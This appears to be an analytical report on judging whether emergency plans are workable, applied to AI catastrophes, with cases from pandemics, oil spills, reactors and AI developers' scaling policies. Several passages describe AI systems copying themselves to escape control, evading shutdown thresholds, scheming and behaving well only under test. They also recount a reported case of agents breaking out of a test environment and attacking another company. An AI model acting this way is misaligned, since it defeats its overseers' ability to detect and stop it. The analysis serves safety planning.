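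Mengesha and colleagues say the preparations failed because planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Hallett lists widespread infection without symptoms as a feature of past influenza pandemics too. She describes a bigger gap, the lack of a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly in an emergency. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the inquiry's finding that nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns before Covid-19.

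In October 2016, the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe outbreak. The exercise's report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Having a plan therefore did not stop officials from discovering that it was inadequate, and if anything it helped by giving them something to rehearse. They then failed to act on enough of what they had found, and Hallett criticized the failure to learn sufficiently from past exercises.

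Even so, Cygnus could reveal only some of the problems. The scenario began with the virus already widespread, so participants practised coping with a pandemic rather than slowing one down. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair’s Statement* says that the 2011 strategy was "never in fact properly tested".

The strategy is an awkward case for Clarke because it admitted limits. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and concentrated on dealing with the consequences. That was frank, and perhaps correct for influenza. But an organization can also underestimate what it can do, and the assumption gave officials little reason to build the tools that might have slowed a different virus. Hallett faulted the strategy for not adequately considering prevention.

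The inquiry also gives little support to the claim that unrealistic plans do some good. Hallett credited health workers, scientists, volunteers and many others with sparing the country a worse outcome, but did not credit the strategy. She still recommended better planning rather than less, including a new strategy for all large emergencies, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and a published action plan within six months of each exercise. She also recommended "red teams", outsiders who challenge the government's plans and advice.

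### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first that year and the UK second. Early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more Covid-19 cases and deaths, which made preparation look useless or even harmful.

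Those studies did not compare like with like. A country with good laboratories records more of its Covid-19 deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age:

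mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate

A country that had 30,000 deaths, but would have had 20,000 at American rates, has a ratio of 1.5. Before the adjustment for age, countries with higher index scores had slightly more excess deaths, though the difference could have been chance. After the adjustment they had fewer, with a correlation of −0.39, so the index accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between countries. After a further adjustment for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

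The finding depends on which estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used those of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The relationship disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. Those estimates rely more on reported Covid-19 deaths, so they may miss deaths in countries with poor records, but models that fill the gaps in other ways can also be wrong. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, though they published the results that went against the index.

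The separate results for plans are more relevant to Clarke's argument. After the adjustment for income, countries with a national public health emergency plan had slightly lower mortality ratios, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same was true of countries that exercised their plans. The strongest result was for the index's "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness, public trust in government and the quality of infrastructure. It was also the only category still associated with fewer deaths when the researchers used the other two sets of estimates. Rose and colleagues (2021), members of the index's team, examined the first 500 days of the pandemic, and the GHS Index summary of their study likewise pointed to social, political and governance factors.

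A high score can be very misleading. The United States had the best score in the world, but its mortality ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest ratios, but all three are islands, which made it easier to control who came in.

These results suggest that a plan by itself does not save many lives. They don't show that plans cause deaths, because countries with plans did not clearly do worse once the researchers had adjusted for age and income. But the index did not separate realistic plans from unrealistic ones, and a mixture of helpful and harmful plans could produce the same weak average result.

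### Which premises hold up

The best-supported premise is that an unrealistic plan can let a dangerous activity go ahead, because in some industries the law requires a plan before work can start. The premise about learning has some support from San Bruno and from the UK's response to its exercises, but Cygnus shows that people can also learn from testing a bad plan. The weakest premise is that belief in a plan lowers vigilance and spending on prevention. It is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from accidents in which tight budgets could have had the same effect.

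Even if every premise were true, admitting a plan's limits would make people safer only if someone then used the admission to demand better protection or to stop the activity. Alyeska had admitted that even a fairly small spill would leave oil on the shore, but tankers kept sailing. Suffolk County, by contrast, acted on its doubts by refusing to plan, and the Shoreham nuclear plant never opened.

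## How to tell a workable plan from a fantasy document in advance

People can find many of a plan's faults before a disaster. Eleven years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, an Alaskan official found most of Alyeska's equipment broken or missing, and Exercise Cygnus exposed gaps in the UK's pandemic preparations more than three years before Covid-19. By asking six questions, reviewers would have found most of the faults in the plans for oil spills, reactor accidents and pandemics. The list was compiled for this report from the literature on those plans, and nobody has tested it as a set.

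- Do the responders own the equipment and powers they need, or have a firm claim on them?
- Has anyone handled the same kind of event before?
- Is there a fixed trigger, and a named person with the authority to act on it?
- Is the response faster than the harm?
- Have the planners run an exercise hard enough to fail, and published what went wrong?
- Have they written down what they cannot do?

All six concern whether a plan could work, not anyone's motives for writing it, and the evidence on each can favour the planners.

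No published work appears to apply Clarke's term to plans for AI catastrophes, though some comes close. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how leading AI companies use their public safety documents to establish authority and legitimacy. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that AI companies' rehearsals for the aftermath of a catastrophe serve as "useful fiction" for members of Congress. Both are mainly about persuasion rather than whether the plans would work.

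### Applying the checks to a document

Checking whether a plan has the means it needs is mostly a matter of counting. In Alaska, Randy Bayliss needed only a list and a pencil to see that Alyeska had committed the same boom to three tasks. The equivalent for an AI company is to list the machines it could switch off immediately without anyone's permission. It can stop a model in its own data centre, but not one on a customer's computers or a copy that somebody has stolen. Several organizations may also be relying on the same help, such as one cloud provider's emergency team. Mengesha proposes that companies and agencies file their response plans with a public registry, along with the resources committed to each, so that officials could spot such overlaps.

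Past experience supports a plan only if the earlier event resembled the one being planned for in the ways the response depends on. Alyeska had dealt with plenty of oil, but on sheltered water.

The trigger and the authority should be specific enough that two readers would agree on whether the trigger had occurred and whose job it was to act. "If two engineers confirm that a model is running outside our network, the duty officer shuts it down" meets this standard, while "We will respond promptly to serious signs of danger" does not. IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, suggests asking staff what counts as an incident, whom to notify, and who can make the "no-go" decision to stop operations. These questions lack complete answers for the gravest AI incidents. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds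 for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Asking whether planners admit their limits is the least reliable check, because limits are easy to admit. UK planners were frank about the limits of their influenza strategy, and the country was still badly prepared. The absence of any admission is more informative. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, examined five documents from AI developers and accused the companies of communicating in ways that "hide the hard problems". The developers have since revised several of those documents, so the accusation needs checking against the current versions.

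These checks come from plans that failed, so identifying those same plans again would not show that the checks work. They may also be too strict, since officials have improvised some large evacuations successfully. A plan that fails a check might still succeed, but its readers have less reason to count on it.

### Whether the response is faster than the harm

A response begins to limit the harm only after several steps, and the times add up:

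response time = time to detect + time to verify + time to decide + time to act

The figures in this example are invented. A model has copied itself onto rented computers, and the number of copies doubles every three hours. A monitoring program flags the odd traffic after 6 hours. Analysts take 12 hours to rule out innocent explanations, managers take 4 to decide what to do, and the cloud companies take 2 to cut the machines off. The full response takes 24 hours, enough time for eight doublings, so one copy has become 256.

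Suppose responders can trace and remove about 1,000 copies at once, but some will escape if there are more. If a single copy starts spreading and the number doubles every three hours, it passes 1,000 after 30 hours. The cloud companies act after 24 hours, so the plan works with 6 hours to spare. If the number doubles every two hours, it passes 1,000 after 20 hours and reaches 4,096 by the time the companies act, so the plan fails even though everyone followed it.

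The arithmetic also shows where preparation would help. If the cloud companies acted twice as fast, the response would take one hour less. Letting the duty officer decide alone would save up to four hours, but in the faster case the response would still come slightly too late. Cutting verification from 12 hours to 4 would bring the total down to 16 hours and the number of copies back to 256.

However, if 49 in 50 alarms have innocent causes, a company that skips verification to respond faster will cut off blameless customers 49 times for each real incident. An automatic cut-off skips both verification and the decision to act, and its false alarms may be tolerable for a single data centre. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. The most drastic measures,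 which are meant for the most dangerous events, therefore need the slowest decisions.

Harm from AI might spread much more slowly than this, which would give responders more time, but only once they had noticed it. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), a question-and-answer article from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that loss of control would probably not happen overnight. A slow incident has no dramatic start, and detection could take up nearly all of the response time. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its agents worked together over several months to break out of a secure test environment and then attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. An 18-hour response after detection would be quick by most standards, but it would help little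 if detection took months.

### When every part has to work

A plan can also fail because it needs too many things to go right. Mengesha and colleagues studied what governments would need in an AI crisis and listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. They also wrote nearly thirty scenarios, covering loss of control, biological threats, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. They chose the scenarios to be as different from one another as possible, not for their likelihood.

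In a pilot published in August 2026, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities against the scenarios. They asked whether a scenario created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any of them. In 62 percent of the combinations of capability and loss-of-control scenario, the government would have needed something that it had to prepare in advance, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks.

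The pilot gives no probabilities, but it is easy to see what a requirement for 12 capabilities does to a plan. Suppose each is available with probability *p*, independently of the others:

chance that all 12 are available = *p*¹²

A government that was 90 percent sure of each of the twelve capabilities would have only a 28 percent chance of having them all. At 95 percent each, the chance rises to 54 percent, and to reach 90 percent, each capability would have to be available more than 99 percent of the time. Spare capacity helps a great deal. If the government had two independent ways of doing each task, each available 90 percent of the time, at least one would be available 99 percent of the time, and the chance of covering all twelve tasks would rise to 89 percent.

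Real capabilities are not independent, since a government with good staff and clear laws will probably have more of them than a chaotic one. If all 12 were always present or absent together, the chance of having the full set would be 90 percent, the same as for a single capability. The 28 percent estimate is therefore too low if capabilities tend to occur together and each really is available 90 percent of the time.

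But the crisis may make them fail together. Suppose each capability is available 98 percent of the time when communications work and 18 percent of the time when they don't, and communications work 90 percent of the time. Average availability is still 90 percent, and the chance of having all 12 rises to about 71 percent. But if the plan itself requires officials to shut down the networks, communications will be down every time they use it, and their chance of having all 12 is practically zero. An AI system working against the response could also deliberately attack the weakest capability. A government needs the probability that applies during the emergency, which it cannot get by averaging over ordinary days.

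The count of 12 is uncertain because the researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two of them rating each combination. They describe the results as tentative. It is also the largest count for any scenario, so many events would require fewer capabilities. If a second team found substitutes for half of the 12, the chance of success at *p* = 0.9 would rise from 28 to 53 percent. But 52 capabilities have not yet been rated, and some of them may also prove indispensable. The pilot is therefore poor evidence of how likely a government is to fail, but better evidence that a partial set of capabilities may be worth very little. Anyone can apply the same calculation to another plan by counting the steps that must all succeed.

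### What people can learn from an exercise

In July 2004, officials from more than fifty organizations met in Baton Rouge for five days to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow hurricane with 120-mile-an-hour winds sent water over the levees into New Orleans, displaced more than a million people and destroyed at least half a million buildings. The officials broke into groups to plan how to rescue people from the flood, house them and treat the injured.

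Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city. Participants in the exercise had predicted the problems well, including flooded neighbourhoods, people stranded on roofs and hospitals without power. Some of their planning was useful too. Rescuers in boats took people to the nearest high ground, much as the groups in Baton Rouge had planned. But the participants had not finished the plans for moving people on from there, and a shortage of money delayed the follow-up workshops. Buses did not begin to evacuate the thousands of people sheltering in the Superdome until three days after the storm.

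The exercise's planners expected more than 60,000 deaths, far above the counts for Katrina, which range from about 1,400 to 1,800. One reason is that they assumed only a little over a third of residents would leave beforehand, and at least 80 percent did. Planners often underestimate what people will do for themselves. The exercise's important finding was that nobody had settled the transport arrangements, and officials would have learned the wrong lesson if they had judged the exercise by its predicted death toll.

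The Hurricane Pam exercise was a planning workshop, so it could show participants that they needed buses but not whether the buses would come. Testing that requires calling the bus depot without warning. Even then, a failure is more informative than a success. A crew that cannot load a barge in a drill is unlikely to manage it at night in the snow, but one successful drill rules out only a plan that fails nearly every time. Even ten successful drills in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a plan that fails about one time in four, even if the drills were as hard as the real event.

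A rehearsal's subject matters as much as its result. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had been privately gaming out what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot 'Day After' Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026). But the exercises reportedly dealt with the public and political revolt afterwards. A company could do well in such a rehearsal without learning whether it can stop the attack. And because the exercises were private, outsiders cannot learn from any failures.

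Holding an exercise also doesn't show that the threat is real. Lawson recalls a 1996 RAND study with a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the actual war with Iran, Lawson writes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson still thinks contingency planning is important, and one wrong guess is a reason to rehearse several different events rather than to abandon planning.

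### Reactor shutdown

Since nobody has managed a large AI catastrophe, people who plan for one borrow from fields with longer records. Some of these comparisons may be good, and others may be only superficial. The most important difference between AI and these fields is usually whether the thing being controlled can adapt to the controls.

Gruetzemacher cites the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, known as a scram, as a model for automatic AI cut-offs. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When an instrument reading passes its limit, the current stops, the rods drop, and the chain reaction ends within seconds. No one has to verify or decide anything, and the rods also drop if the magnets lose power.

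Much of this carries over to AI. Engineers can fix a limit in advance and build a cut-off that disconnects the machines if it fails. Gruetzemacher recommends this. The company can also test the cut-off on a schedule, as reactor operators do.

A reactor's control rods work as well on the thousandth use as on the first, because a chain reaction can't adapt to them. An AI system working against its operators might find out which readings trigger a shutdown and stay below them, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone shuts it down. A reactor is also in a single building. If copies of a model are running in forty places, the operator needs a way to shut down each one, and missing one may make the other shutdowns ineffective.

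Even without adaptation, a reliable cut-off can leave most of an emergency to be dealt with, as it did in two nuclear accidents. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, as did the three running at Fukushima. All four cores still melted, at least in part, because the fuel kept producing heat after the chain reaction had stopped, and the cooling failed. Similarly, switching off a model does not restore a power grid it has damaged or recall a pathogen it helped someone make.

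### Trading halts

Stock exchanges in the United States stop all trading for fifteen minutes if a leading share index falls 7 percent in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20 percent. Regulators introduced such rules after the crash of October 1987. The rules halted trading four times in March 2020, so they have been tested in practice.

The comparison with a stock exchange's trading halt suits the runaway competition between AI agents that Gruetzemacher describes, because a pause gives people time to look at what is happening. A false alarm also does little harm, since the shares are still there fifteen minutes later. But an exchange can halt its own trading, while agents that buy electricity, move money and book transport deal through thousands of companies in many countries. Somebody would have to arrange the pause with all of those companies beforehand.

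Traders can also anticipate a halt because they know the rules. In January 2016 China introduced trading halts for when the stock market fell by 5 and 7 percent. Investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell before the next halt, which pushed prices down faster. The rules closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then abandoned them. These investors were trying to protect themselves, not to defeat the halt, and AI agents instructed to protect their owners' money might well do the same.

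The distinction between an accident and an adversary is less sharp than it looks, because a rule can change the behaviour of anyone who expects it to apply. Trading halts can still serve as a model. They have survived for decades in the United States, and regulators have adjusted them after watching how traders responded. An AI version would probably need similar adjustments, and its designers should expect the first attempt to go wrong.

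### Computer-security incident response

Cybersecurity teams have the most relevant experience, because their opponents adapt. A human intruder who loses one account will use another, so teams have learned to watch quietly until they know every way in, then close them all at once. They also know how to preserve evidence, work through the night and hand over to the next shift. These skills would be useful if an AI model were misusing a company's network.

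The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that the usual methods of incident response assume three things that are untrue of AI systems: that software behaves the same way each time, that staff can patch the flaw, and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs. A language model may behave differently when an analyst runs it a second time. Programmers can't correct a model's tendency to deceive as they would a faulty line of code, because it is spread over billions of numbers and nobody knows which of them to change. The logs may record what the model did without revealing why.

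RAND calls firewalls and similar safeguards essential but says they may not be enough, and warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A company's own AI agents don't have to break in as an intruder would, because the company gives them passwords and permissions to do their jobs. Its security staff may also be using the same model to search the logs. Investigators would then have difficulty using the old tactic of watching quietly, since the system under investigation could be reading their messages.

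The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns of are hypothetical, and a model would need many stolen passwords to hide them. But the idea extends something security teams have already seen, since ordinary criminals leave hidden ways back into networks. Responding to an AI system resembles ordinary security work if the system is about as resourceful as a skilled human intruder. It is unknown how far the resemblance holds for more resourceful systems. A planner who cites the security industry's record to show that a plan would work against them is reasoning as Alyeska did when it treated its experience with small spills as evidence that it could handle a large one.

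### Safety cases from aviation and nuclear power

A safety case is a tool for preventing disasters, but developers may rely on one when deciding that they can release a model without stronger emergency measures. British nuclear regulators adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for advanced models, partly because it was already common in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

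Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests mainly on the careful decisions engineers made from the first drawing onwards, and test flights are only a small part of it. Many AI safety cases concentrate on release, and say little more than that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that the success of safety cases in other fields is a reason to use them for AI only if AI developers also adopt the techniques. They do not reject the idea, and they credit the AI work with rigorous testing methods, but they want developers to gather evidence from the start of development until the model's retirement.

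A further problem is that a model may adapt to being assessed. MIRI notes that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. An aircraft wing, for example, bends the same amount whether or not an inspector is present. A model that could recognize a test might behave well only while the test lasted, which would make the developer's best evidence of safety worthless. The remedy proposed by Feakins and colleagues would help a little, because a model has less influence over records of what developers trained it to do than over its test answers, but those records still don't establish what the model learned.

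Outside review seems to be the part of the method that transfers best. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. They found substantial new concerns that affected how far the argument applied. They also warned that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Google DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing an argument that outsiders could criticize.

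*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about whether safety cases will make AI safer. Sceptics expect them to have little effect on the least responsible companies and fear that they will give false assurance. That fear is reasonable, because the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed obvious faults, and an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might be able to hide its faults.

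### Whether experience with AI builds faster

A developer could answer much of this by saying that it is far easier to learn from experience in AI than in nuclear power. Reactor operators had three famous accidents to study in the 32 years from Three Mile Island to Fukushima. AI incidents are much more frequent. Millar's list for the summer of 2026 includes the attack on Hugging Face, further breaches that OpenAI announced on 16 September, and Google's announcement two days later that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. AI companies can also rehearse failures easily, whereas reactor operators can't melt a core for practice. A company can put a model in a sealed copy of its network, let it misbehave and try to contain it, several hundred times in a night.

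This is a strong reply, and it makes AI different from every hazard Clarke studied. A thousand rehearsals without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3 percent, which no evacuation planner could hope to show. Frequent small incidents also give staff practice at finding the right telephone number at night. For a single model misbehaving inside its developer's own data centre, a company that does this work could soon have better evidence for its plan than Alyeska or LILCO ever had.

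However, the 0.3 percent figure applies only to events like the rehearsals. If a model can tell that the network is a copy, the company has measured only how it behaves in copies. RAND warns that models may operate differently in testing environments. Models also change every few months, so a drill with last year's model may be a poor guide to how a more capable successor would behave. Experience with many small incidents can even mislead planners, as it did in Alaska.

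Mengesha doubts that people can learn by doing in the worst cases. Other fields built their ability to coordinate over decades, often after disasters. In AI the harm may be greater and the time to respond shorter, so waiting to learn from a disaster would be undesirable or impossible. This argument is weaker for moderately serious incidents, which people can survive and study, and several have already happened.

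Easy rehearsals also leave out the steps that depend on other people. A company can simulate a model escaping to a rented server, but not whether the server's owner will answer the phone, or whether a foreign government will agree to disconnect a data centre on an American company's word. LILCO trained 613 bus drivers but never found out what the county police would do. To find out how others would respond, an AI company would have to phone the server's owner on an ordinary weekday, ask for a machine to be cut off, and time how long it takes.

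## Developers' promises to hold back dangerous models

A company can hold back its own dangerous model without relying on outsiders, because it controls the computers that train the model. It can stop the training, keep the model from customers, or restrict what its own staff do with it. Unlike the planners in Clarke's cases, who lacked the means to do what they had promised, an AI company nearly always has the means to stop. But it might not stop if a rival were about to release something better.

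### How an if-then commitment works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each kind of harm, OpenAI describes how a model could contribute to it and sets a capability threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have allowed.

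Staff then test whether a model has crossed the threshold. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. Automated tests cover the stages of making a weapon, including how to fix problems in the laboratory, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores count as a warning. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory experiment.

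If the model has crossed the threshold, the "then" half of the commitment applies. OpenAI must guard the model against theft during development. Before release, it must also have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for users who get around the refusals, and giving access only to people it trusts. Staff report on how well the safeguards work, and the panel advises whether they reduce the risk enough. Top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI should not release the model until it has better ones.

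This procedure depends on people agreeing that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are too weak, and that the release should wait, whereas a reactor can shut down automatically. Some judgement is unavoidable because a test score is only indirect evidence of what a terrorist could do with a model, but the people making that judgement lead a company that loses money by delaying the release.

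### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. In the key sentence, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the matching safety procedures.

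Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organization GovAI, the 2023 exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second, much broader version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

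Anthropic removed the general promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the most demanding safeguards in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception or condition |
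|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | whenever the required safeguards were not ready | an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | whenever the required safeguards were not ready | another developer passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | if it had a clear lead, or if its safeguards were weaker than those of uniformly careful rivals | applies only to "highly capable" models |
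| 3.4, July 2026 | as in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | as in 3.0 |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when at least one close competitor is careless, which is the situation it says it is preparing for.

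The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model below that bar could still help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep protections against that danger at least as strong as its existing ones, but does not promise to stop if they prove inadequate.

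The sentence about strongly considering a pause dates from April 2026. Anthropic (2026) described it as a clarification, since the company had always been free to pause. That is accurate, but the company is also free not to pause.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

The main argument concerns competition. Suppose five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the chance falls from 10 percent to 8, or by less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. The chance could even rise if that company had been doing much of the safety research. Anthropic argues that in such a race "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

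But all five companies can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the chance stays at 10 percent. Anthropic has made the argument somewhat harder to use as an all-purpose excuse. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors are doing the same, it must publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with theirs and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

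Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had further reasons for the change. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could oblige the company to stop. Karnofsky also argued that the strongest protection against theft, Level 5 on a scale devised by RAND, is not currently possible. According to Mowshowitz, he also thinks companies know too little about future AI to choose binding commitments well.

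This incentive problem applies to every if-then commitment. If a warning brings a heavy penalty on the developer, the developer has a reason to disable the tests that could trigger it. Removing the penalty makes warnings easier to give but also less useful, because nobody has to act on them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already considered a pause unlikely, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not honour in practice. They valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, including some used only internally. But they worried that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", that other companies would weaken their promises without offering anything in return, and that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for the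 regulation that its own argument implies is needed.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. As part of his evidence, he cites a critic's complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

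Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Hubinger maintains that he was describing the limits at the time, not promising that they would never change. But readers do not normally understand a commitment as a description of present intentions. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the change, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy but let down people who had believed its employees.

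Habryka does not think Anthropic should have kept the promise. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said he had never believed in it. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost.

### Which of Clarke's categories the versions fit

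The 2023 policy was partly an operational plan. Anthropic later built the protections for the next level of capability, and it still has them. But it never clearly defined the safeguards required for the higher levels, and some of the security that people expected at those levels may be impossible. Even so, the policy would not have been a fantasy document if Anthropic had been certain to stop on reaching a level it could not handle. The promised pause made the rest of the policy believable. Without it, the plan for the higher levels was symbolic, and if Habryka's account is right, it persuaded many people.

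Version 3.0 is closer to the candour that Clarke wanted from organizations. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", referring to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic needed no licence to continue training, whereas an electric utility that wrote this about a reactor could hardly have obtained one.

Anthropic also leaves itself free to build such models. The word "cannot" here covers both guaranteeing that a very advanced model is safe, which no company can do, and declining to build one, which any company can do. Anthropic argues that being the only company to decline would do no good. That may be true, but it is a judgement about competitors, not a limit on what Anthropic can do.

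An admission also depends on the quality of the assessment behind it. Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports, and its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether each assessment is adequate. Version 3.4 of the policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that matters for judging the overall risk.

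Anthropic promises to show these reviewers everything except what it must withhold for legal reasons, which would be a real check. Without such a check, a Risk Report could give false assurance, because outsiders can hardly tell whether the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. The policy also accepts that the argument that a model poses little risk of sabotage may at first rest heavily on the model's limited abilities. Any argument that relies on limited abilities will weaken as models improve.

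### What OpenAI promised at the "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a second, higher threshold, called "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The framework lists no safeguards for this level. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

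Read literally, the halt lasts until somebody writes the standard. A stricter part of the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while it develops a Critical model. But in April 2025 nobody had worked out what those safeguards were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, noted this gap and said the framework was not "much of a commitment". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

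OpenAI too may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's second version, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

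### What OpenAI halted in August 2026

OpenAI's promise was tested on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

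OpenAI had already stopped some work for a different reason, the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. According to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra, but some Astra training continued under the new rules.

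Those rules required OpenAI to run untrusted code in sealed environments and to separate risky work from the internet, so that a model could not escape through a single breach. Automated detectors had to check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Few companies would use that much merely for show.

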